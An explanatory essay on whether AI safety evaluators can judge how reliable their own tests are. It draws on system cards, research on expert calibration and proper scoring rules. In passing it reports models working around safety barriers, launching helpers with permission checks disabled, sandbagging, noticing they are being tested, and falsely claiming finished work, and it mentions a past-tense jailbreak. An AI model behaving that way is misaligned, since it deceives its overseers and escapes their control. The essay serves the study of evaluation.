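# How well AI safety evaluators can judge the reliability of their own methods

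## What safety evaluators claim, and what it means to be right about a method

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models for the harm they could cause, usually before their developers release them. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models and also give early access to outside evaluators, including government institutes and nonprofits. They look for harms ranging from a chatbot giving someone step-by-step instructions for making a poison to a model secretly sabotaging the company that uses it. A developer usually uses the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards, and publishes them alongside the model in a document called a system card.

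A safety evaluator forms two beliefs, one about how dangerous the model is and one about how likely the test was to reveal the danger if it was there. The second belief gets far less attention, even though the first is only as good as the test behind it. An evaluator who trusts a weak test too much may clear a dangerous model, or hold back a harmless one because of a false alarm. An evaluator who trusts a good test too little may dismiss a real warning, or restrict a harmless model with safeguards that annoy its users without protecting anyone.

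### Four kinds of evaluation

Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs or situations that make a model behave harmfully. It requires attackers, time, instructions and access to the model, and it produces a record of successful attacks or ratings from the people who tried. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards, describes a typical case. Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemical defence to develop catastrophic weapons scenarios with the model's help, generally using an earlier copy without the usual safeguards. The specialists then rated the model's uplift, meaning how much its help improves what a person can do, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could offer). The biologists' median rating was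 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

Those ratings bear on a threshold that Anthropic calls CB-2. A model crosses it if it can substitute for the few specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold and released Fable 5.1 to the general public, keeping the tighter biology restrictions it had put on the previous model. It limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. They add that the results depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. As a small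 example of how much team members can differ, the three chemists' ratings were apart by most of the length of the scale.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it is trying. The evaluator chooses a fixed set of tasks and a way to score them, and works to bring out the model's full ability with better tools, more attempts and more computing time, which is called elicitation. The evaluator then compares the model's score with a threshold or with the scores of human experts. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks for which Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable ability. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts had averaged about 0.22. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening done by DNA-synthesis companies. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out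 of ten, while even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern required ten out of ten.

Anthropic concluded from this mixed picture that the model might be able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It was not fully confident, so it treated the model as if it had that ability and added classifiers that check for dangerous exchanges in real time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is more explicit. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An internal group recommends the safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

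Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *Safety by Measurement* that completing a dangerous task proves a model can do it, while failing shows only that the model failed with the prompts and tools the evaluator used. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that even a perfect measure of ability would not be a measure of risk, because risk also depends on who gets the model, what they connect it to and what obstacles they face.

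A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do, such as deceiving a user or exceeding its instructions. Grey and Segerie call this "propensity", as distinct from capability, since a model may be able to do something it rarely does. The evaluator puts the model in many situations where it could misbehave, counts how often it does, and usually compares the result with those of earlier models. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more than Claude Opus 5 and less than two other recent models. It was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check, and less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Anthropic also monitored the model's work inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety barrier or started helper programs with their permission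 checks switched off. Counts from staged tests are especially hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

Behaviour tests alone rarely determine whether a model is released. They feed into the last of the four kinds, the judgment-based risk assessment, in which people weigh mixed evidence without a fixed rule to reach a conclusion about risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists model evaluations, outside research, market analyses, talks with experts, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents as evidence. The conclusion is typically expressed as a phrase. For example, one central claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe misalignment (harmful aims or tendencies) is "very unlikely" to pervade a model without the company's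 knowledge. Four narrower claims support it, two worded "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

In April 2026 Anthropic judged the overall risk from a model called Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". By the September card for Mythos 5.1, its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left the company less sure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, issued three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls judgments of this sort "ultimately a function of vibes", though he says in the same passage that they lead to good decisions most of the time. He disputes one of the November decisions, on whether the newest model speeds up AI research too much, and complains that nobody has said what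 higher biology score would have changed the company's mind.

### The model, the test and the evaluator

Mowshowitz's two remarks are consistent if we separate three questions: whether the model is dangerous, whether the test predicts how the model will behave in the world, and whether the evaluator's confidence in the test is warranted. A company can correctly judge whether each model it releases is dangerous while nobody knows the answer to the other two questions.

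Evaluators' conclusions tend to combine, in one sentence, a claim about the model, a report of the evaluator's confidence, and an assumption about how reliable the method is. In a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR was making a judgment about the model ("unlikely") and describing its own state of mind ("uncertain"). It based both on access to the model through its programming interface and some information from Anthropic. How well such evidence predicts what a model will do inside a company is a separate question.

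Predictive validity is how closely test results track the real-world outcome they are meant to forecast. To measure it, someone has to collect test results for many models and then see which models go on to cause harm. This is difficult because catastrophes are rare, so there are few outcomes to compare the results with. A test that works can also look like one that doesn't. If a bad score leads the company to add safeguards, and the safeguards prevent the harm, the record will show a bad score and no harm.

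Whether an evaluator's confidence is warranted depends on the evidence they had at the time, and a single outcome can easily be misleading about that. Ruth and Tomas, two invented evaluators, each want to know whether a new model will help criminals seriously damage computer systems. Ruth's test has given a clean result for fifty comparable models, forty-five of which never caused such damage. Her new model also gets a clean result, so she concludes with 90% confidence that it is safe. Six months later, a gang uses it to shut down a hospital. Tomas wrote his test last week and has compared it with nothing. His model also gets a clean result, he declares it safe with 99% confidence, and it never hurts anyone.

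Ruth's confidence was warranted even though her conclusion was false, while Tomas reached a true conclusion with more confidence than he had grounds for. A company that judged its evaluators by this one outcome would promote Tomas. It would make the same mistake if he had been 99% sure that a model was dangerous and had been right by luck. Ruth's reasoning also has a weakness, because her forty-five out of fifty supports 90% only if the new model is "comparable" to the old ones. A model that is much more capable, or that behaves differently when it notices a test, may not be.

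### Calibration, discrimination and ranges that are too narrow

One case reveals little about Ruth or Tomas, so judging an evaluator takes a series of forecasts, checked separately for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Discrimination is how well the evaluator can tell which cases will turn out badly.

Suppose three of ten models cause a serious incident within a year of release, and Alice had given each model a 30% chance of doing so. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because she expected three incidents in total and three occurred. But they have no discrimination, because she gave every model the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the whole group, and so did not indicate which models to worry about.

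Boris gives 90% to each of the three bad models and 70% to each of the other seven. He ranks every bad model above every good one, which is perfect discrimination, but he is far too alarmed, because his numbers imply between seven and eight incidents. Clara gives 10% to each of the three bad models and 1% to each of the rest. Her ranking is the same as his, but she is not alarmed enough, because her numbers imply less than half an incident.

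Which forecaster is most useful depends on the decision. A company that wants to know how many incidents to prepare for should ask Alice. A company that can hold back only three models should ask Boris or Clara. With enough past cases, it could also correct their numbers, because it would have learned that a 70% from Boris means almost no risk. No correction can add information that Alice never had. In real life, ten cases would be far too few to establish any of this. A scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, can reward both qualities at once.

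Evaluators can also make two different mistakes about their own methods, and the word "overconfident" tends to blur them. Suppose a red-teaming procedure catches 60% of dangerous models. An evaluator who believes it catches 90% overrates the method. A colleague correctly says 60%, but adds "give or take two points", based only on ten models already known to be dangerous, of which the procedure caught six. That range is too narrow, because the usual 95% confidence interval for six out of ten runs from about 26% to about 88%.

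The difference matters to whoever has to act on the figure. Overrating a method makes a clean result look more reassuring than it is. Too narrow a range hides how little anyone knows, so a board that hears "58 to 62%" has no reason to pay for more testing, while one that hears "26 to 88%" has a strong reason to. The opposite errors are also possible. Someone who underrates the method, thinking it catches only 20% of dangerous models, will ignore good evidence, and someone who insists after a thousand cases that the figure could be anything is refusing to learn from them.

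### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues give the standard statement of this worry. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". In the terms used above, they are saying that the tests have poor predictive validity. They trace the gap to three sources.

Many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For instance, a model can often pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score. In some experiments, models have also scored below their actual ability, a pattern known as sandbagging.

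Even a sound score may not predict how a model behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of their more reliable counterparts.

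Nobody can foresee every way people will use a model. For example, researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

Tests can err in either direction. Bengio and colleagues say that tests often seem to overstate how useful a model will be in practice, because real tasks are messier than test items. When the skill being tested is dangerous, this error makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A model can also look safer than it is if it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) or if evaluators haven't tried the phrasings that would reveal the skill.

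But the evaluation gap is a weakness of the tests, and it doesn't show whether evaluators misjudge how well the tests reflect the world. If a procedure catches six dangerous models in ten, an evaluator who reports a 60% detection rate has judged it correctly, while one who reports 90% has overestimated it. Finding out which kind of evaluator is more common would require comparing how reliable evaluators think their tests are with how reliable the tests turn out to be.

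Evaluators seem to know about the problem. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA-screening test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a biologically viable design. It classed its result on running covert influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the people the model was supposed to influence were simulated. In April it disclosed errors in its evaluation processes, and in August it listed as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

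Admissions like these have some value, but they are not quantified. "More common than we believe" could mean slightly more common or ten times more common, and a reader cannot tell how much the author lowered the final estimate because of it, or whether the author lowered it too much. The change from "very low" to "low" is just as hard to interpret. The earlier rating may have been too confident, or it may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, with the company revising it when the evidence changed, as a well-calibrated forecaster would. A single revision is not enough to tell which. A long series of revisions, nearly all in the same direction, would suggest a bias, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next correction should already have made it.

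## What other professions show about experts' confidence in their own judgment

AI safety evaluation is a young profession, so its members have short track records. Psychologists have compared experts' confidence with their accuracy in older professions since at least the 1960s, and we can use their findings to decide what to expect of an evaluator before looking at any AI tests. The findings differ a lot between professions. A clinician's confidence in a diagnosis is a poor guide to whether it is right, but when American weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains roughly 70% of the time.

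### Clinicians and doctors

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published one of the earliest and best-known experiments on experts' confidence in their own judgment, which is retold in the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Oskamp gave 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates a case study, in four parts, about a man of 29 called Joseph Kidd, who had had trouble adjusting as a teenager. The first part briefly introduced Kidd as a war veteran who worked as a business assistant, and the later parts covered his childhood, his education, and his time in the army and afterwards. After each part, everyone answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about Kidd and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20% on average.

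After reading the opening part, the participants answered 26% of the questions correctly and were 33% confident on average. After reading the last part, they answered 28% correctly and were 53% confident.

The same thing could easily happen to a safety evaluator. Every test the team runs adds to the file on a new model, and someone who has read a long file will tend to feel that they understand the model. They may be wrong if the later tests don't bear on the question.

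Thirty-two people reading about one man can't settle much, but there are many more studies of this kind. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, combined 36 of them, published between 1970 and 2011. In these studies 1,485 clinicians made judgments about mental health, such as a diagnosis or the risk that a patient would become violent, and rated their own confidence. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24. (Zero would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.)

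A correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy is small. Suppose clinicians are right half the time, and we sort their judgments into a more confident half and a less confident half. With that correlation, they would be right in 57.5% of the more confident half and 42.5% of the other. Their confidence therefore tells us something about their accuracy, but too little to rely on heavily.

Miller and colleagues present the weak relation between clinicians' confidence and accuracy as fairly good news, because most scholars in the field had assumed it was even weaker. They also found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative results, so the true relation may be a little stronger. Confidence matched accuracy least well when clinicians made repeated judgments, as Oskamp's participants did.

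A correlation measures something like discrimination, but not calibration. A clinician who was 30 points too confident about every patient could still have a high correlation.

Doctors' opinions of their own skill are a closer parallel to evaluators' opinions of their own methods. For *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (2006), Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues looked for studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an exam, a simulated patient or a supervisor's rating. They kept 17 studies from 725 articles, and these contained 20 comparisons. Self-ratings had little or no relation to the outside measure, or an inverse one, in 13 comparisons and a positive relation in the other seven.

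In one of the studies that found an inverse relationship, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in injecting a knee joint, and observers then scored their performance on an artificial knee. Those who were more confident tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.25). A course narrowed the gap between their confidence and their skill, but they were still overconfident afterwards.

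In another study, 17 British general practitioners with extra training in children's palliative care listed what they still needed to learn, and researchers compared the lists with diaries of their work. The doctors had noticed the gaps in their biomedical knowledge, which medical training had taught them to look for. But they had missed 8 of the 11 most important needs, which had to do with ethics, communication, coping and teamwork. An AI evaluator's list of known limitations may have the same weakness, since people with a background in machine learning will most easily notice machine-learning problems.

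Some doctors judge themselves well. Among 178 doctors, those who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox did better on test cases. But the count of seven positive results out of 20 may be too high, because one of them comes from a study of depression and anxiety in which the doctors who considered themselves more sensitive to hidden emotions were significantly less accurate. Doctors also underestimated themselves. In New Zealand, some general practitioners who said they knew little about a subject then did well on a test of it.

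Davis and colleagues note that many of the studies were small, that only one mentioned keeping the outside assessor from seeing the self-ratings, and that the measures varied too much to average meaningfully. But poor self-assessment was about as common among experienced doctors as among trainees. *Confidence and certainty in medical diagnoses within acute healthcare*, a review of 77 articles, likewise found that doctors' confidence in their diagnoses was poorly calibrated regardless of experience.

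### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service has given the public a probability of rain since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, looked at results from everyday forecasting and from experiments, and concluded that forecasters could give reliable (that is, calibrated) probabilities for rain and temperature.

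An earlier experiment of theirs suggests that this ability depends on how forecasters express their uncertainty. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), Murphy and Winkler worked with four Denver forecasters who had an average of 26 years' experience, including nearly six years of making probability forecasts. Two of them gave a range of temperatures that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the day's high or low, and a wider range with a 75% chance. The temperature fell inside these ranges almost exactly as often as they had predicted. The other two had to use a range of fixed width, 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit, and state how likely the temperature was to fall inside it. Their probabilities were considerably too high on average.

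Forecasters in the same office, predicting the same weather, were well calibrated on one form of question and overconfident on another. Only two forecasters answered each form, so the difference might come from the people rather than the questions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expert who is well calibrated on one task will be well calibrated on others. An evaluator who gives sound probabilities for next month's benchmark scores may be far off about whether a model will ever sabotage its developer.

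*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that the Weather Service's rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated and unbiased but somewhat weak on discrimination, which was Alice's weakness in the previous section.

Some weather forecasts are badly calibrated, too. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of the company's forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Its near-term forecasts were well calibrated when they gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90%, but not when they gave one below 30% or above 90%. Overall, the company predicted rain too often, especially in the warm season. Some of its worst figures were at the ends of the scale, where safety evaluators make many of their most important statements.

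### How much of the overconfidence comes from the experiments

Some psychologists think that experiments like these make people look more overconfident than they are, partly because of how researchers pick their questions. Suppose someone asks you which of two German cities is bigger, and you choose the one with a famous football team. That rule is sensible and usually works, but a researcher who wants an interesting quiz will tend to pick pairs where it fails, so you will look overconfident for having trusted it.

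Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting tested this idea in 1991. On an ordinary general-knowledge quiz, German students' confidence was about 14 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The gap disappeared when the students answered questions about pairs of cities drawn at random from all the large cities in West Germany.

*The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) found that people were overconfident about hard judgments and underconfident about easy ones, even when they only had to compare things they could see. A researcher can therefore produce either result by choosing harder or easier questions.

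Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's answers can look like overconfidence. Suppose Hanna, an invented evaluator, reaches one conclusion about each of 300 models. Each conclusion has a 70% chance of being right, and Hanna's sense of this is correct on average, but the number she writes down varies at random. She writes 50% for a hundred of the models, 70% for another hundred and 90% for the rest, so her average is exactly right. In each group, 70 of the 100 conclusions turn out to be right, so someone who checks only her 90% statements will call her badly overconfident, while someone who checks only her 50% statements will call her underconfident.

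These are good objections, and they rule out shortcuts such as lowering a safety evaluator's confidence by the 14 points from a general-knowledge quiz. Random error may also explain part of the common finding, reported by Davis and colleagues among others, that the least skilled people judge themselves least accurately. Some of the lowest scorers had a bad day they hadn't expected, which makes their self-ratings look inflated.

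But Oskamp's main result still holds. His participants answered the same 25 questions four times, so the choice of questions can't explain why their confidence rose by 20 points while their accuracy hardly changed. Random variation can't easily explain it either, because it would mostly cancel out in an average over 32 people. The choice of questions may well explain some of the initial gap between confidence and accuracy.

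For anyone who has to act on a confidence statement, it doesn't matter much whether the statement is biased or noisy. Either way, when Hanna says 90%, she is right 70% of the time. If her numbers were biased, the remedy would be to lower all of them, but since they are noisy, it would help more to average her judgment with other people's, or with her own from another day.

Even if quizzes show overconfidence because researchers pick hard questions, the finding may still apply to AI evaluators. Easy cases, such as a small model that fails every dangerous task, need little judgment. Evaluators have to use judgment when tests disagree or a score lands near a threshold, so their work may be more like the researcher's hard quiz than the random pairs of cities.

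### How confidence survives without accuracy

Misplaced confidence often persists even after people see how their judgments turn out. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) tried to explain why in *Psychological Review*, and they summarised their answer in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981).

Judgments that lead to action, such as hiring decisions, can produce selective feedback, meaning that people learn the outcomes only for the cases they approved. An employer, for example, almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. People also tend to remember how many successes they have had instead of working out their success rate, and they rarely look for evidence that they are wrong.

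Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 90 of them would do it well. An assessor approves 50 at random, and about 45 of them succeed. He sees a 90% success rate and concludes that he is a good judge of character, though he used no skill. About 45 of the 50 people he rejected would also have done well, but he never finds that out.

It gets worse if we compare him with the best and the worst assessors possible.

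| Who picks the 50 | Approved who succeed | Success rate the assessor sees | Rejected who would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 50 of 50 | 100% | 40 of 50 |
| Someone tossing a coin | 45 of 50 | 90% | 45 of 50 |
| The worst possible judge | 40 of 50 | 80% | 50 of 50 |

Even someone who approved all ten bad candidates would see 80% of his choices succeed, and would probably be pleased with his results. We need the last column to tell these three people apart, and none of them can see it.

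The results depend heavily on the base rate and the share of candidates he approves, neither of which has anything to do with skill. The base rate here is 90%. If only 50 of the 100 candidates were any good, the coin-tosser would see half of his choices fail and might start to doubt his judgment. If he approved 90 of the original 100, even the worst possible choice would give him 80 successes, or 89%, so his record would be almost no evidence of his skill.

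A safety team that learns only about the models its company releases is in the same position. Suppose 90 of 100 models would do no serious harm, and the team clears 50 at random while the company holds back the rest. About 45 of the released models would do no serious harm, giving the team a 90% record. If 99 of the 100 were harmless, which is closer to the truth for catastrophes, the team would average 99% without running any tests. It also wouldn't find out that nearly all of the models the company held back were harmless, so a team that is far too cautious could stay that way for years.

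This slightly complicates Ruth's case from the previous section. She was right to be 90% confident about the next comparable model, but she had no grounds for crediting her test. If she had picked fifty models by tossing a coin, they might have been harmless just as often. Her confidence will still be accurate as long as new models resemble the old ones. But if only half of the next generation is harmless, about half the models a useless test clears will be dangerous, while Ruth still expects to be right nine times in ten.

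Acting on a judgment can also change the outcome. Einhorn and Hogarth's *Behavioral Decision Theory* describes a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can predict which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They tip well, perhaps because of the service, and he becomes more confident in his predictions. In AI safety, a correct warning can lead to safeguards that make it look like a false alarm. When a team calls a model safe, the company may watch it less closely and find fewer of its problems, so the judgment can look correct even if it was wrong.

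A waiter who gives better service to customers he expects to tip well could test his predictions by giving bad service to some of them and good service to some of the others, though it would cost him some tips. The equivalent for a safety team would be to release a few models it believes are dangerous, which no responsible company would do. But while an employer loses access to the applicants it rejects, an AI company keeps its rejected models and can go on testing them or use them under close supervision. That won't show what criminals would have done with the models, but it can reveal some that were wrongly judged dangerous.

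### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

In the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army by watching them in field tests and interviewing them. He felt that he got to know the candidates and could predict how well they would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet his feeling of understanding each candidate stayed just as strong. He named this unjustified confidence the "illusion of validity".

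Gary Klein, another psychologist, had the opposite experience. He studied fire commanders, who often have to act before they have time to compare options. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out, and used it if it seemed likely to work, and the plans they chose this way mostly worked.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a paper by two researchers who had expected to disagree, sets out two conditions they agreed on for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment has to be regular enough to learn from, and the expert has to have had a good chance to learn it through practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition is met. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making is real but emerges only under certain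 conditions.

Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how they knew. Infections in newborns produce regular signs, and nurses soon learn from a blood test whether their hunches were right. Weather forecasters are in an even better position to check their judgment, because they see whether it rains and their forecasts don't affect the weather.

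Kahneman and Klein's conditions fit AI evaluation quite naturally, although the two men were not writing about it. Each of the four kinds of evaluation meets these conditions to a different degree.

A red-teamer who attacks a model usually sees within seconds whether the attack has produced a forbidden answer. Anyone who does this all day can become very good at it, as chess players do, so an experienced red-teamer's hunch that a certain kind of attack will work deserves respect. There is less reason to trust a team's belief that there is nothing left to find, because the team gets feedback on it only if an outsider later finds a successful attack and makes it public. If nobody does, the model may be robust, or the people who broke it may have kept quiet. Specialists who rate how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon also lack feedback, because they don't get to see whether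 the plan would have worked.

Capability evaluations produce scores quickly, and a model usually does about as well when the test is run again, so evaluators can learn to predict scores. They can also learn that their elicitation fell short, because other people sometimes get better results from a model after its release. If nobody does, the evaluators still can't tell whether they had found the model's limit. To learn whether a high score means that the model can do real damage, they would need trials with real people and real tasks, which are slow and scarce.

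Whether behaviour evaluators can learn how reliable their predictions are depends on how common the behaviour is. If a model often claims to have finished work that it hasn't, users will notice within days, and evaluators can check their predictions against thousands of real conversations. They could become as well calibrated about this as weather forecasters are about rain. They can't learn this way about a model that would sabotage its developer once in a million tasks. Evaluation awareness adds another problem, because the patterns that evaluators learn in tests may not hold elsewhere.

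Evaluators get the least useful feedback on judgment-based risk assessments. Someone who concludes that catastrophic harm from a model is "very unlikely" will probably wait years to learn whether any occurs, and by then the company will have replaced the model several times. The harm probably won't occur, but that would also be the expected result if the risk were ten times as high. Kahneman received statistics from the officer school, but most risk assessors will never get feedback that clear, so their feeling of certainty is very weak evidence, even when they are intelligent, careful and right.

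Reputation can't fill this gap. Kahneman and Klein write that researchers who study expertise in the field usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. This works for fire captains because their colleagues can see how far a fire spread and compare it with other fires. When colleagues can't see the outcomes either, they may admire whoever sounds most confident or worries most.

### How far the comparison goes

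None of these studies looked at people who test AI models, so they can give us only a starting expectation. It is reasonable to expect an evaluator's confidence to be weak evidence of accuracy where feedback is slow or selective, and much better evidence where feedback is quick and complete. We should not assume in advance that evaluators err towards calling models safe. The Weather Channel overstated the chance of rain, and a team that rejects harmless models is corrected no more often than one that approves dangerous ones.

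AI evaluators have some advantages over clinicians. They can run the same test many times, write down beforehand what result would change their minds, and try again with better tools. The participants in Oskamp's study had only a case file about one man and could not question him. Evaluators also usually work in teams, so some of the random error in their individual judgments may cancel out.

Experience also goes out of date faster for AI safety evaluators than for most doctors and weather forecasters. Knees and cold fronts are much the same from one decade to the next, but an AI model may differ a great deal from the one its developer released six months earlier, so an evaluator can spend years learning how models behave that nobody uses any more.

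Expectations based on other professions should also give way quickly to an evaluator's own track record, such as two hundred forecasts with known outcomes. But most evaluators express their confidence in phrases like "somewhat unlikely", and nobody can check forecasts worded this way until the evaluators say what they mean by those phrases.

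## Turning an evaluator's confidence into a forecast that can be scored

Suppose a safety evaluator writes, "We are confident that the risk of this model deceiving its users is low." A few months after release, a newspaper reports that the model told a customer it had backed up her files when it hadn't. The evaluator can say that one case among millions of conversations is still a low risk, and a critic can disagree. They have no way to settle this, because the evaluator never said what counts as deceiving, what rate counts as "low", or what probability "confident" meant.

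Many forecasts about AI are also too vague to score clearly. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of old forecasts, includes one from 2023 by Jessica Taylor. She thought that models might well solve a certain word puzzle by 2025, but probably not "something nearby that's easy for humans". Taylor later marked this as false, though she could have defended it, since a forecaster can nearly always find another nearby puzzle that models fail.

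### Writing a forecast that someone else can check

To make the sentence about deception checkable, the evaluator has to specify the event, the population of uses, the period, the probability or range, and who will judge the outcome and by what measurement. She has to do this before anyone can see the outcome.

"Deceiving users" covers too much, so she picks a form of it that leaves evidence. The model tells a user that it has done something, such as running a test, and the log of its actions shows that it hadn't. She limits the population to replies in the company's coding tool, where such logs exist. For the period she chooses the second and third weeks after release, because in the first week many people are only trying the model out. A second AI model, with instructions that nobody may change, will flag suspicious replies, and two people at an outside organisation will check each one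 against the log. Her forecast then reads:

> If the company releases the model with its current safeguards, we give an 80% chance that, on days 8 to 21, the model will falsely claim to have taken an action in between 10 and 60 of every 100,000 replies in the coding tool. Our best guess is 25. The outside checkers will count the cases in a random sample of 200,000 replies, and their count is final. If the company withdraws the model or changes the safeguards before day 21, the forecast is void.

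She sends a dated copy to the checkers before the release. The forecast includes a condition about safeguards because a good warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If the company adds safeguards, she can write a second forecast for the new version.

The company or a regulator still has to decide whether 25 in 100,000 is acceptable, and people who disagree about that can use the same forecast.

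OpenAI researchers have published forecasts much like this one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and decided in advance on the period, the graders and how they would score their predictions.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

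Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecaster who says 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The largest possible penalty is 1.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

With this rule, the same 70% forecast costs 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't.

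Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that Brier was looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't play. To see why his rule works, suppose an evaluator privately believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and is wondering what number p to write down. She expects a penalty of

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

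She can't reduce the 0.21, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other part is zero if she writes 70% and positive if she writes anything else. Under the logarithmic score, her expected penalty is −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is also lowest at p = 0.7. It is 0.61 if she writes 70% and 0.76 if she writes 90%.

Not every reasonable-looking rule rewards honesty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, an evaluator who is 70% confident would expect to lose 0.42 by writing 70% and only 0.30 by writing 100%. A company that used this rule would train its evaluators to exaggerate. Statisticians call a rule "strictly proper" if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by writing what she believes. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) says that "honesty is the best policy" under a proper rule. That is true at least for someone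 who cares only about the score, but an evaluator who will lose her job if she frightens investors may care about other things.

Now take two invented evaluators, Nadia and Victor, who forecast the same five events for the three months after a model's release.

| Event | Happened? | Nadia's forecast | Victor's forecast | Brier: Nadia | Brier: Victor | Log: Nadia | Log: Victor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
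| An outsider publishes a way past the safeguards | Yes | 70% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| The model beats the previous one on a named hacking test | Yes | 60% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| False claims of finished work become more common | No | 40% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| The company withdraws a feature for safety reasons | No | 30% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
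| The model gets around a security barrier inside the company | Yes | 20% | 1% | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.23** | **0.20** | **0.67** | **0.95** |

Victor has the better Brier score because he was closer on four of the five events, but he has the worse logarithmic score because he gave only a 1% chance to something that happened. Forecasting 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69, and Victor's logarithmic score is worse than what someone who knew nothing could have got this way.

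Five forecasts are far too few to show which of them is better, but more forecasts won't necessarily make the two rules agree. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The company therefore has to choose a rule that fits its purpose, before it knows which forecaster that rule would favor.

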